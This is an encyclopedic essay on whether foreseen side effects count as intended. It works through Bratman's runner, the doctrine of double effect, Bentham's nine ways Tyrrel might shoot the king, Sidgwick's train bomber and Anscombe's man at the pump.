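# Direct and indirect intention: whether foreseen side effects are intended

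## Ends, means and side effects

A person directly intends the results she is trying to bring about. Most acts also have results that she foresees but isn't trying to bring about, and philosophers, theologians and judges disagree over whether she intends those too. Some say she intends them indirectly, while others say she only foresees them. The disagreement matters because much of ethics and criminal law depends on what someone intended. In *Intention and side-effects* (2009), the legal philosopher John Finnis traces both the modern law of negligence and the line between murder and manslaughter to the distinction between intended results and side effects.

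In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes a woman who decides to run a marathon. To take part, she has to get to the track by nine in the morning, so she works out which bus to catch. She also knows that the race will wear down her shoes, and it does. Bratman holds that she intends to be at the track by nine but does not, in a normal case, intend to wear down her shoes.

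Suppose a woman is going to a track to run a race. Running the race is her *end*, what she acts to achieve and wants for its own sake. Getting to the track by nine is a *means*, something she brings about because it helps her achieve the end. She intends to be there at nine even if the race is her only reason for going. The wear on her shoes is a *side effect*, a result of her act that is neither her end nor a means to it. People also cause side effects they don't foresee, but those are not in dispute, so "side effect" here means a foreseen one unless stated otherwise.

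One way to tell an intended effect from a side effect is to ask whether the action would have failed without it. The legal philosopher Antony Duff writes in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* that an intended effect supplies at least part of the agent's reason for acting, so the action at least partly fails if the effect does not come about. If the runner reaches the track at ten and misses the start, her plan has failed, but if she finishes the race and finds the soles of her shoes unworn, she has still done what she set out to do and may be pleasantly surprised.

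Whether worn soles are a side effect of running depends on the runner's purpose. Suppose a shoe company pays a tester to run until the soles give out, so that its engineers can see where they fail first. The tester covers the same distance as the marathon runner and ruins the same kind of shoe, but for her the wear is a means to getting paid. A side effect can also be welcome. The marathon runner might be sick of her old shoes and glad of an excuse to replace them, but the wear is still a side effect as long as she is not running in order to wear them out.

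### Three questions about the shoes

The runner example raises three separate questions. Does she intend to wear down her shoes? Does she wear them down intentionally? Does either answer affect whether she may run in them, or how much she is to blame afterwards? People who seem to disagree about the first question are sometimes disagreeing about the second or third.

Whether the runner intends to wear down her shoes and whether she wears them down intentionally are different questions. "Intend" describes her state of mind, while people apply "intentionally" to what she did. Bratman thinks the answers can differ. He imagines that the runner consciously notes, while running, that she is wearing the shoes down, and that the shoes matter to her for some other reason, perhaps because they are a family heirloom. He thinks most of us would then say that she wore them down intentionally. Yet neither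 detail changes what she is trying to do, so he sees no reason to say that she has acquired a new intention to ruin the heirloom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) also holds that a person sometimes does intentionally what is only a foreseen and unintended consequence of what she intends.

Other philosophers hold what Bratman calls the Simple View, on which anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do it. They must therefore say either that the runner intends to wear down the heirloom or that she does not wear it down intentionally.

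The third question concerns morality and law, and a "no" to the first does not settle it. Suppose the runner's brother has an equal claim to the shoes, and she tells him after the race that she only meant to run a marathon. He can believe her and still hold her responsible, because she knew what the race would do to the shoes and ran in them anyway. On Bratman's account, we call actions intentional partly to pick out what people have to answer for, and this can affect how we classify the runner's action without affecting what we think was in her mind. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that nobody escapes responsibility for foreseen bad consequences by pleading that she did not desire them.

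Whether the runner was allowed to use the shoes is also a separate question from how much she can be blamed for using them, and intention might bear on only one of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a view on which an intention to harm does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but can show what was wrong with the person's reasoning about what to do. It associates this view with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, among others.

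### The broad view and the strict view

There are two main answers to the first question.

On the broad view, a person intends the foreseen side effects of her act as well as her ends and means. A runner who foresees that she will wear down her shoes therefore intends to wear them down, whether or not she wants to.

On the strict view, a person intends only her ends and her means. A runner, for example, does not intend to wear down her shoes, even if she is certain that she will.

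In *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Moschella (2023) sets out the strict view. On this view, someone who chooses to act adopts a proposal, which contains the end she seeks and whatever she considers necessary, in her plan, to reach it. She does not intend anything else, even effects that she foresees with certainty or could not possibly have separated from what she wanted. Moschella also holds that people are morally responsible for side effects. If she turns down a dinner with friends to work on a paper, she does not intend to make them feel snubbed, but she accepts that they may, and their friendship may suffer.

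*Direct intention*, which some writers call *purposive*, is intention towards ends and means. *Indirect intention* is a person's relation to a foreseen side effect, on views that count this relation as a kind of intention. Jeremy Bentham called it *oblique*, a word that English lawyers still use, and others call it *non-purposive*. People who hold the strict view can use these terms to describe what their opponents believe, but they deny that indirect intention is intention.

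In this debate, means count as directly intended. The runner directly intends to get to the track, even though she wants to be there only for the sake of the race. If she indirectly intends anything, it is a side effect such as the wear on her shoes. The word "indirect" is slightly unfortunate, because in ordinary English doing something indirectly means doing it by way of something else, so readers might think it applies to means.

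### Killing in self-defence

The best-known attempt to give the distinction moral weight is the *doctrine of double effect*, also called the principle of double effect, the thesis that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. Accounts of its history usually begin with "Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?", a short article in the *Summa Theologica* by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas.

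Aquinas argues that killing in self-defence can be lawful because "nothing hinders one act from having two effects, only one of which is intended". Defending oneself may both save one's own life and kill the attacker. Aquinas holds that a person's intention determines what kind of moral act he performs, and that what lies outside the intention is accidental. The defender intends to save his own life, which is natural to any creature, so his act is not unlawful on that account. Augustine had written that he did not agree that one man may kill another to avoid being killed, unless he is a soldier or holds public office. Aquinas takes him to be condemning the man who intends to kill in order to save himself.

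He adds that a defender who uses more violence than necessary acts unlawfully, however good his intention, because the act is out of proportion to its end. He also holds that a private person may not intend to kill his attacker. Soldiers and officers of the law may, if they do so for the public good, but even they sin if they act from private hatred.

It is uncertain whether Aquinas meant by this what later theologians took him to mean, because the word "intend" can be read in two ways. Joseph Mangan, a Jesuit theologian, reviewed the dispute in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949). If Aquinas uses the word only for a person's ultimate end, Mangan explains, then he forbids the defender to kill for the sake of killing but lets him choose the attacker's death as a means of staying alive. Several early commentators read him that way, as did Vicente Alonso in a long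 dissertation of 1937. If "intend" also covers means, then Aquinas forbids killing as a means too, and allows the death only as a side effect.

Mangan prefers the second reading. His best evidence is that Aquinas writes in the article itself that a soldier may *intend* to kill as long as he refers the killing to the common good. Such a soldier kills as a means, so Aquinas must be using the word for means as well as ends. Mangan admits that Aquinas ties intention to the ultimate end in another work, and he claims only that his own reading is more reasonable.

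### The four conditions

Whatever Aquinas meant, later Catholic moralists turned the idea into a general rule. Philosophers today normally set out the doctrine in Mangan's form, according to PhilPapers' *The Doctrine of Double Effect*. In this form, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold at once.

Mangan also gives a case to test them on. In the First Book of Maccabees, a Jewish fighter named Eleazar sees an enemy elephant in royal harness and concludes that the king is riding it. He fights his way to the animal and stabs it from below, foreseeing that it will fall on him. Mangan thinks the doctrine can justify what Eleazar did, where the bad effect is his own death.

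1. *The action in itself must be good or at least indifferent.* One looks first at what the person is doing, before counting up what comes of it. If the act is already wrong, a good result will not rescue it. Attacking an enemy's elephant in battle is something a soldier may do.

2. *The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one.* Eleazar wants to destroy the king and is not trying to die. Had he been tired of life and picked the elephant for that reason, he would have failed this condition, although an onlooker would have seen exactly the same deed.

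3. *The good effect must not come about by means of the bad effect.* The elephant's fall is supposed to kill the king, and it will also kill Eleazar, but Eleazar's death does nothing to bring the king down. The order that matters here is causal. In a similar list from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, the good effect may come later in time than the bad one, so long as the bad one does not produce it.

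4. *There must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.* The good at stake has to be serious enough to justify accepting the harm. The chance to destroy a hostile king may be reason enough for a soldier to give up his life. The chance to destroy an unusually tall elephant probably is not.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. Many readers take it to require that the good effects add up to more than the bad. Moschella rejects that reading because, on her account, basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common unit of measurement. Peter Cataldo, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists five things that the Catholic tradition weighs: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* also requires a person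 to avoid the bad effect if he can get the good one without it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer goes further and argues that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some extra risk or burden themselves to reduce it.

### What the doctrine does not permit

The doctrine does not permit every unintended harm, although people often read it that way. Its fourth condition also requires a good enough reason for accepting the harm. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine may intend only to relieve the pain. He has still done something terrible, and the doctrine does not justify it, because relieving that pain is not nearly a good enough reason for accepting the patient's death. Similarly, an officer who shows that he did not intend the civilian deaths in an air raid has not yet shown that the raid was permissible, or that he is not responsible for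 the deaths. Mangan finds the same point in Aquinas, who holds that a person defending himself acts unlawfully if he uses too much force, even if he intends only to save himself.

The doctrine allows some intended harms. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life damages the patient's body as a means, perhaps with regret, but hardly anyone thinks she acts wrongly. The doctrine applies to harms that one may not cause as a means to a good end, and the standard example is killing an innocent person. Traditional Catholic teaching makes this prohibition absolute. In some secular versions, a harm caused as a means only needs a stronger justification than the same harm caused as a side effect.

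A person can accept the doctrine without holding the strict view, although Mangan's wording suggests otherwise. On the broad view, anyone who foresees a bad effect intends it, so no one who foresaw the harm could meet his second condition. But someone who holds the broad view can restate that condition in terms of direct intention, requiring only that the bad effect be neither an end nor a means. It is also possible to hold the strict view without accepting the doctrine. A philosopher can agree that the runner did not intend to ruin the heirloom and still deny that this affects whether she was allowed to run in it.

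## The stag hunt and the bombed train: Bentham and Sidgwick

The terms *direct* and *oblique* intention come from Jeremy Bentham, an English legal reformer and early defender of utilitarianism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to the pleasure and pain they produce. He planned *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) as the opening part of a criminal code, and its eighth chapter distinguishes the ways people can intend the results of their actions.

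Bentham begins by separating the act from its consequences. You may intend to touch a man without intending to hurt him, and hurt him anyway. Less often, you intend the consequence but not the act that causes it. For example, if you run at a man to knock him down and crash into someone who steps between you, that person may fall against your target and knock him over. You intended the fall but not the collision that caused it. Bentham insists, however, that you must at least have started the act on purpose. If the other person chooses to knock your target down while you are still planning to do it, you did not intend that fall, even if it delights you. At most you intended to cause a similar one later.

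### Links in a chain

Bentham calls a consequence *directly* intentional when the prospect of it was one of the causes that led the person to act. He calls it *obliquely* intentional when the person had it in mind and thought it likely, but the prospect of it was not one of those causes.

The links in the chain are prospects that lead a person to act, not events. The marathon runner takes the bus partly because she expects to be at the track by nine, so that prospect is a link. She also expects her soles to wear down, but that isn't part of why she acts. A person can therefore directly intend something that never happens, as the runner does if the bus breaks down.

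Bentham then divides direct intention in two. A consequence is *ultimately* intentional if it is the last outward event in the chain, so that the sure prospect of it would have moved the person even if it led to nothing further. It is *mediately* intentional if the prospect of it moved him only because it seemed likely to bring about something else. The two kinds correspond closely, but not exactly, to ends and means, because Bentham counts only outward events. On his account, a man who kills for the pleasure of killing intends the death ultimately, even though one could say he wants it for the sake of the pleasure.

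### Nine ways to shoot a king

Bentham illustrates this with a story from David Hume's history of England. King William II was hunting stags when Sir Walter Tyrrel shot him with an arrow, and he died of the wound. Bentham keeps the event the same and supposes nine different things about what Tyrrel had in mind.

| | Bentham's supposition | His classification | Distinction it illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|
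| 1 | Tyrrel never thinks of the king's death, or thinks there is no danger of it | Unintentional | Intentional or unintentional |
| 2 | He aims at a stag, sees that he is as likely to kill the king, and shoots | Obliquely intentional | Direct or oblique |
| 3 | He kills the king out of hatred, only for the pleasure of destroying him | Directly and ultimately intentional | Ultimate or mediate |
| 4 | He kills the king in order to rob the body | Directly but only mediately intentional | Ultimate or mediate |
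| 5 | He wants to kill the king and has no other aim | Directly and exclusively intentional | Exclusive or inexclusive |
| 6 | He tries to hit the king's hand and leg with one arrow, and hits the leg | Conjunctively intentional | Conjunctive, disjunctive or indiscriminate |
| 7 | He means to hit the hand or the leg but not both, and would rather hit the hand | Disjunctively intentional, with preference | With or without preference |
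| 8 | He means to hit the hand or the leg but not both, and does not care which | Disjunctively intentional, without preference | With or without preference |
| 9 | He means to hit the hand, the leg or both, as it may happen | Indiscriminately intentional | Conjunctive, disjunctive or indiscriminate |

Bentham uses the Tyrrel who kills from hatred to illustrate intending a death "ultimately", that is, not as a means to a further end. The Tyrrel who has no other aim illustrates intending it "exclusively", with nothing else motivating him at the same time. If Tyrrel hated the king and also hoped to frighten the rest of the hunting party, he would intend the death ultimately but not exclusively.

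The later cases deal with people who have more than one target. In the conjunctive case, Bentham imagines the king bending to pluck a thorn from his right leg with his left hand, and Tyrrel trying to cripple both limbs with one arrow. The arrow hits only the leg, but Tyrrel still intended both wounds.

Only the stag case involves a side effect. In all the other cases where Tyrrel acts intentionally, he is trying to hit the king.

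### As likely the king as the stag

In the stag case, Tyrrel sees a stag running and the king riding in the same direction. He wants to kill the stag and has no wish to kill the king. He also sees that if he shoots, he is as likely to kill the king as the stag. He shoots anyway and kills the king.

Bentham calls this death intentional. "Obliquely" only describes how Tyrrel intends the death, much as "mediately" describes how the robber intends it. Bentham therefore holds the broad view.

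Bentham's threshold for oblique intention is also low. A result can be "likely" enough even when the person thinks it will probably not happen. If one arrow cannot kill both the king and the stag, and the two deaths are equally likely, neither can have a probability above one half, and the chance that Tyrrel misses both brings each below it. English courts have since moved to a much stricter test, virtual certainty.

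Duff defines degrees of foresight differently in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. He says that a person foresees an effect as certain if he fully expects it, as probable if he thinks it more likely than not, and as merely possible if he sees a real chance of it but expects on balance that it will not happen. By those definitions, Tyrrel does not foresee the king's death as probable, because the arithmetic gives it at most an even chance. Duff would consider someone reckless at worst if he foresaw a harm as merely possible.

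Bentham's two hunting accidents also do not cover every case. Suppose Tyrrel thinks there is one chance in twenty that he will hit the king. He has thought about the death and sees some danger of it, so the first supposition does not fit him. But he does not think the death likely, so he does not meet the definition of oblique intention either.

A threshold of likelihood creates a further difficulty. In one of Duff's examples, a surgeon performs an operation that will probably kill her patient but is his only chance of survival. She knows that his death is likely, and the prospect of it is no part of her reason for operating, so by Bentham's definition she obliquely intends the death of a patient she is trying to save. A threshold of certainty avoids this result, because a surgeon who is certain that an operation will kill her patient cannot be performing it to save him.

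The lower threshold has some support, though. Duff discusses Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. Suppose Barrett thought the bomb would probably kill someone, hoped it would not, and did nothing to prevent the deaths. Duff doubts that such a hope makes him much less responsible than a bomber who is certain of the deaths. But Barrett might have called off the plan if he had been certain, which suggests he was less willing to kill. Duff leaves the question open.

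### What Tyrrel knew

Bentham returns to Tyrrel in his ninth chapter, which is about *consciousness*, his term for a person's awareness of the circumstances in which he acts. An act is *advised* with respect to a circumstance if the person knows about it, and *unadvised* if he does not. It is *misadvised* if he believes in a circumstance that does not exist or does not have the importance he gives it.

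Bentham adds seven more suppositions to show different ways Tyrrel might not know what he is doing. He may not know that the king is riding so near. He may know where the king is but not that the arrow could carry so far. Someone may have poisoned the arrow without telling him. The king, hidden by leaves, may be galloping into the arrow's path. Tyrrel may not have foreseen that the wound would go undressed until the next day because the king is far from court.

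The last two suppositions involve false beliefs. In one, the leaves make Tyrrel think he sees a bank of earth between himself and the king. Bentham calls this an error about a *preventive* circumstance, because a real bank would have stopped the arrow. In the other, Tyrrel believes William is a usurper riding up to attack the rightful king. This is an error about a *compensative* circumstance, one that would have produced enough good to outweigh the harm.

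Bentham uses these cases to state when an intention to act carries over to a consequence. The person must act intentionally, know all the circumstances on which the consequence depends, know that they matter to it, and not wrongly believe that something will prevent it. If these conditions hold, Bentham says, the consequence "cannot but be intentional", whether directly or obliquely. So if Tyrrel knew that the king was coming to meet the arrow, knew how probable a dangerous wound was, and did not imagine a bank in the way, he must have intended the king's death. Bentham writes that Tyrrel may not have positively wished for it, but "in a certain sense he intended it".

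The mistaken loyalist meets these conditions too. He knows that his arrow may kill William and is wrong only about the good that the death will do, so he intends the death. Bentham still allows that the loyalist's intention may be *innocent*, because the good would have outweighed the harm if the facts had been as the loyalist supposed. So showing that Tyrrel intended the death does not settle whether his intention was bad.

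Bentham gives little argument for extending intention to everything a person knowingly brings about; he says that it is plain. The phrase "in a certain sense" even suggests that he sees another sense in which a Tyrrel who only wanted venison did not intend to kill anyone. He explains at more length why the classification is useful.

### Why a legislator wants the distinctions

Bentham thinks that the harm of a crime extends beyond its victim, and that how far it extends depends partly on the offender's state of mind. This gives him a utilitarian reason to care whether Tyrrel hated the king or shot at a stag and missed, even though the king dies either way.

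Bentham argues that when someone robs you on the road, other people suffer *alarm*, because they fear that the same will happen to them. They also face *danger*, a real chance that it will. An involuntary act produces neither. If a workman shoves a bricklayer off a house and he lands on a passer-by, people in the street have no reason to fear the bricklayer, though they may have reason to fear the workman. A groom who gallops round a street corner and rides someone down gives people some reason for fear, and more if the street was crowded and he was going fast. Bentham thinks the wider harm is greatest when the person fully intended the consequences and had no false beliefs about the circumstances.

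This helps explain why Bentham counts oblique intention as a kind of intention, alongside direct intention. Someone who hears that Tyrrel shot at a stag when the king was just as likely to be hit has good reason not to go hunting with him, even if he was aiming only at the stag. Duff similarly reads Bentham as counting both kinds as intention because he saw no crucial moral difference between them.

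Bentham says his distinctions bear on punishment. A legislator can make an intention to cause some result part of the definition of a crime. Knowledge of a particular circumstance can make an offence worse, and ignorance or error can be a reason to reduce the punishment. In a footnote, he divides intentions more finely, considering whether a person intended the direction of a bodily movement, its speed, and how much of the body moved. He admits that some readers will find this trifling, but thinks such details may come up in a trial for homicide.

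Bentham holds that what matters is whether a person intended the last stage of an act. Whether he intended the earlier stages may also matter, but only as evidence of whether he intended the last. If a man aims at your cheek and puts out your eye, the last stage is the blow to the eye. He will probably have trouble proving that he did not intend it, but he will find this easier to prove if he never meant to strike you at all.

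Bentham also warns against confusing intentions with motives. When we say that someone meant well, he thinks, we are usually approving of the motive. He gives the example of a man who, out of malice, prosecutes you for a crime he wrongly believes you committed. The prosecution harms you and benefits nobody, and the motive is one that everyone calls bad. Yet the prosecutor expected to get a criminal punished, which Bentham counts as a public benefit. The *intention* was therefore good, because the results would have been good if his belief had been true.

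Bentham does not think the legislator can get around this by sorting motives into good and bad. In his tenth chapter, he argues that no kind of motive is bad in itself, because every motive is at bottom a prospect of gaining pleasure or avoiding pain. Even malice is a prospect of pleasure, though a wretched one. Any kind of motive can lead to good, bad or indifferent acts.

Bentham thought lawyers had made the confusion worse. They used the Latin phrase *malo animo*, "with a bad mind", and he complained that nobody could tell whether it referred to intention, knowledge, motive, character or some mixture of them. He found Roman law little better. It had a word for deliberate wrongdoing, *dolus*, and another for fault, *culpa*, but it hardly distinguished direct from oblique intention. He guessed that a Roman lawyer would have called a clear case of oblique intention *dolus* as well.

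### The emperor's train

Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, dropped Bentham's adverbs. In *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), he proposed that "intention" should cover "all the consequences of an act that are foreseen as certain or probable". The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe later attacked him for this.

Sidgwick admits that when we speak of someone's intention, we usually mean the consequences he desired. But he thinks we need the wider sense because not desiring a foreseen bad consequence, as an end or as a means, does not free us from responsibility for it. Bratman quotes this point from Sidgwick, who infers that such consequences are "clearly chosen or willed by us".

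Like Bentham, Sidgwick separates intention from motive. A man who commits perjury to save his parent's life has a good motive and a wrong intention. Sidgwick concludes that motives can make an action better or worse, but judgments of right and wrong, strictly speaking, are about intentions. He applies this to Bentham's malicious prosecutor. If it is the man's duty to prosecute and nobody else can do it as well, Sidgwick thinks it would be absurd to tell him not to because he cannot get rid of his malice. The man can refrain from insulting the defendant or taking unfair advantage of him, but if duty and malice would both lead him to exactly the same prosecution, Sidgwick doubts that he can choose to act from only one of them.

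Sidgwick defends his definition of intention with an example in a footnote. A revolutionary blows up a train carrying an emperor and other people. He wants to kill only the emperor, and may even regard the other deaths as a lamentable incident. Sidgwick says that we may correctly describe the man's intention as killing the emperor, but that it would be absurd to say he "did not intend" to kill the other passengers.

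It would be strange for the bomber to say at his trial that he didn't intend to kill the other passengers. People say "I didn't intend to kill them" when a gun goes off by accident, or when they thought the carriage was empty, so the statement suggests that the deaths came as a surprise. A listener may reject it for that reason without believing that the bomber was trying to kill everyone on the train. To separate expecting the deaths from trying to cause them, suppose that the bomb kills the emperor but leaves every other passenger unhurt. The bomber's plan has worked completely, and if he is telling the truth about his regrets, he should be relieved.

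Sidgwick's example is also complicated because the other passengers are inside the train that the bomber sets out to destroy. Even someone with a strict view of intention might hesitate to say that he intends to blow up a full train but not to kill the people in it. Barrett is a clearer case, because his victims lived near the prison and he was aiming at the wall. Duff holds that even if Barrett was certain that the bomb would kill them, he did not act with the intention of killing. If nobody had died, he would still have made a hole in the wall. But Duff also thinks that Barrett would have been fully responsible for the deaths, that he would have killed his victims intentionally, and that the law should count such killings as murder.

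The same is true of the railway bomber. He knew that the passengers would die, he killed them, and he has to answer for it. Sidgwick's example makes all of this hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that the bomber intended their deaths in the way he intended the emperor's.

### From responsibility to intention

Sidgwick argues that we are responsible for foreseen harms and therefore intend them. This inference would be valid if people were responsible only for what they intended. But Sidgwick himself observes that we hold a man responsible for bad consequences he did not intend, if he could have foreseen them with ordinary care.

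Sidgwick adds that, on reflection, we blame a careless man only in so far as his carelessness came from some earlier wilful neglect of duty. But the man willed the neglect, such as leaving a lamp unchecked, and not the fire that followed. So even with this qualification, a person can have to answer for a harm that he did not intend.

One of Duff's examples shows another problem with inferring intention from responsibility. An examiner fails a student's thesis because it is bad, knowing that this will end the student's career. A colleague says that she has intentionally ruined the student and must justify it. The examiner replies that her job is to judge the thesis and that she should not consider the student's career. They disagree about what an examiner has to answer for, though they may agree about everything she knew and wanted. If responsibility settled intention, they would have to agree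 on the duties of examiners before they could say what she intended, which seems the wrong way round.

Sidgwick also says that we choose or will the undesired results, and this may be the stronger part of his case. The bomber could have left the train alone, but he took the emperor's death and the passengers' deaths as a package, and in that sense he chose both. It remains uncertain whether choosing a package means intending everything in it.

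The philosopher Roderick Chisholm comes close to saying so with a principle he called the "diffusiveness of intention". As Duff reports it, if a rational person acts with the intention of bringing about one thing, and believes that in doing so he will bring about that thing *and* another, then he acts with the intention of bringing about both together. Chisholm uses a version of Bentham's hunt in which the archer knows that killing the stag will also kill the king. By the principle, the archer intends the stag's death and the king's death together. Chisholm does not conclude that the archer acts with the intention of killing the king, taken by itself, but he calls the king's death at least a part of what the archer intends.

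Duff objects that "the stag and the king" makes it sound as though the archer were after both. He prefers to say that the archer intends to kill the stag *despite* the fact that this will kill the king. Likewise, Barrett intended to explode his bomb despite the deaths it would cause. This wording keeps the deaths in the description and makes clear that Barrett must answer for them. Someone who holds the strict view can consistently accept it, because "despite" implies that Barrett foresaw the deaths and went ahead anyway, but not that he aimed at them.

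### Footprints in the snow

A different problem for the broad view is that it implies people intend even foreseen side effects that nobody minds. In another of Duff's examples, someone crosses a snow-covered lawn, knowing that this will mark the snow. On Sidgwick's definition, she intends to mark it. She also intends to cast a shadow, wear down her boots slightly and make a faint crunching noise, if she thinks of these effects.

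Someone defending the broad view could answer that all of this is true but not worth saying. Duff discusses a similar reply about the word "intentionally" rather than "intend". If Ian is often drunk, Pat never is, and both are sober at today's seminar, it would be true but misleading to announce that Pat is sober today. The announcement sounds wrong only because it suggests that Pat usually isn't. Similarly, "she intended to mark the snow" might sound wrong only because there is usually no reason to mention the snow.

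Duff rejects this explanation. He thinks that when we say someone did a thing intentionally, we treat her as answerable for it, and that nobody has to answer for a side effect no one has reason to object to. If there were a good reason to leave the snow unmarked, he would say that she marked it intentionally. He still would not say that she intended to mark it, because her reasons for crossing the lawn are the same in both cases.

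The hangover is a harder example for the broad view. A man drinks a bottle of whisky, sure that he will have a hangover in the morning. It sounds false to say that he intended to get a hangover. The point about what is worth saying cannot explain this, because the hangover is unpleasant and counts against drinking the whisky, so it is worth mentioning.

Sidgwick can also reply that he is choosing a technical sense for a word, as lawyers and scientists often do. He recommends his definition "for purposes of exact moral or jural discussion", where "jural" means legal, and it is not false just because it sounds odd in ordinary conversation. It also does little harm in trivial cases. In Sidgwick's sense, the walker intends to mark the snow, but marking the snow is neither good nor bad, so we have nothing to blame her for. A legislator who adopts the definition only needs to ask about the results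 that the law forbids.

This is a good defence of the definition as a tool, but Sidgwick sometimes claims more for it. In the footnote about the train, he says that common usage, "when carefully considered", will also admit his definition. The examples of the snow and the hangover count against that claim. If Sidgwick is only stipulating a definition, he cannot use it to show that people who hold the strict view are mistaken about what the bomber intended, since they are using the word in a different sense.

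In Sidgwick's sense, a bomber who regrets the passengers' deaths has the same intention as one who blows up the train partly to kill them, because both foresee the same deaths. They differ in motive, and Sidgwick allows that a motive can make an act worse. But he holds that right and wrong, strictly speaking, depend on intention, so the difference between the two bombers cannot make one act wrong and the other permissible. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect think that a difference of this kind sometimes can. They can state the doctrine in terms of direct intention, so Sidgwick would need more than a definition to show that they were wrong.

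## The man at the pump: Anscombe's account

Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who had studied with Ludwig Wittgenstein and translated his work, thought Sidgwick's definition of intention was obviously wrong and had badly damaged moral philosophy. In her book *Intention* (1957), she tries to work out what it is to do something intentionally before asking whether the act is right or wrong.

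The year before, Anscombe had publicly opposed Oxford University's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, because as president he had authorised the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She failed to stop it. Wiseman argues in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* that the book grew out of this dispute and others like it.

Early readers found the book difficult. One reviewer, Kurt Baier, admitted that he would probably have stopped looking for its theme if he had not agreed to review the book. Its main example, a man pumping water into a house, is easier to follow.

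### A special sense of "Why?"

Anscombe starts from what a person is doing, whereas Bentham sorted intentions by the prospects that lead a person to act. On her account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. She denies that intentional actions have an extra feature, such as a simultaneous inner event, that unintentional ones lack.

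If you ask the marathon runner why she is walking to the bus stop, she can give a reason, that she wants to get to the track by nine. If you ask a man why he knocked a cup off the table, he may say that something startled him. This answer to "Why?" gives a cause rather than a reason, and he did not knock the cup over intentionally. Anscombe sees a danger of circularity, because we cannot explain intentional action by reasons for acting and then explain reasons for acting by intentional action. So she identifies the relevant question "Why?" by the answers people give when they accept it and the answers they give when they reject it.

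A person rejects the question if he says that he did not know he was doing it, or that the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of a leg as he falls asleep. A person who answers "for no particular reason" accepts the question. Someone who doodles on a napkin for no particular reason is still doodling intentionally. But that answer does not always make sense. If a man carried all his green books up to the roof and told us that he had no particular reason, we would not understand him.

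Anscombe uses the idea of knowledge *without observation* rather than rely on the word "involuntary", which she thinks is as hard to explain as "intentional". A woman going to the kitchen for a glass of water knows where she is going, and why, without watching which way her feet take her. She also knows without looking that her leg has just jerked, but she would need to learn some physiology to find out why.

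This kind of knowledge does not guarantee success. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe (1919—2001)*, a woman writes a name on a blackboard without looking, unaware that somebody has just washed the board and the chalk will not stick. She is wrong about what is on the board, but "I am writing a name" is still the best explanation of why she is moving the chalk. Anscombe compares a shopper's list with one made by a detective following him. If the shopper comes home without the tomatoes on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes down tomatoes that the shopper never bought, the mistake is in the detective's list. Our knowledge of our own intentional actions is more like the shopper's list.

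### One act under several descriptions

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Oedipus to explain Anscombe's claim that actions are intentional only *under a description*. Oedipus met a man on the road and struck him, not knowing that the man was his father. With one blow, he intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father. He could give a reason for hitting the man, but if you asked him why he had hit his father, he would say that he did not know he was doing that. So when we ask whether Oedipus acted intentionally, we have to say which description we mean.

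Oedipus's act was unintentional under the description "striking his father" because he didn't know the man was his father. Someone who foresees a side effect isn't ignorant in this way, so Anscombe needs to show that an act can be unintentional even under a description the person knows is true of it.

### At the pump

A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The leaders of a great state, who are exterminating the Jews, live in the house with their families. The poisoner hopes that better men will take power once these leaders are dead, and he has told the man at the pump about the poison and the plan.

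Suppose first that the man joins the plot. When someone asks why he is moving his arm up and down, he says that he is working the pump. He is working the pump to refill the cistern, and he is refilling the cistern to poison the household. Anscombe gives these descriptions letters:

- A: moving his arm up and down
- B: operating the pump
- C: refilling the cistern
- D: poisoning the people in the house

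The man moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to replenish the house's water supply, and replenishes the supply with poisoned water to poison the household. Anscombe holds that this is one action with four descriptions, and that it is intentional under all of them. We can say that he has four intentions, or that he has one, to poison the household, because he does everything else for that purpose.

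On Anscombe's account, the man moving his arm in the morning is already poisoning the household, even though they may not drink the water until the evening. With that water in the pipe and those people in the house, moving his arm is how he poisons them, so we don't need to find a separate act of poisoning. But the series of descriptions ends at some point. He may be pumping in order to put good men into power, but we would not say that he is putting them into power while he pumps, because too much still has to happen first.

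Anscombe adds that someone cannot do one thing in order to bring about another if he accepts that the other will not happen. If the conspirator learns that the household has moved away and nobody will drink the water, he may keep pumping for the exercise, but he can no longer be pumping in order to poison them.

The pump also clicks as it works. If someone asks the man why he is making that noise, he may say that he didn't know he was. If he had already noticed it, he will say that the pump always does that, which explains the noise without giving any reason of his own for making it. The clicking does nothing to move the water, so it has no place between A and D, and he would carry on as before if somebody silenced the pump by oiling it. But if he began to vary his strokes so that the pump clicked out a tune, he could say that he was doing it for fun. He would then be making the noise intentionally,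 although the tune would still play no part in the poisoning.

If the man expected the noise, Bentham would call it obliquely intentional. For Anscombe, it is not intentional at all.

### The man who only wants his pay

Anscombe then changes the man's reason for pumping. He has no interest in the plot, and filling the cistern is his ordinary job. He learns about the poison and keeps pumping. When someone asks why he poisoned the household, he replies that he did not care about that and was only doing his job.

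Anscombe holds that the worker rejects the question by giving this answer. He has reasons for operating the pump and for refilling the cistern, so he does both intentionally. He has given no reason for poisoning anyone, so his act is not intentional under the description "poisoning people", although he knows that the description is true.
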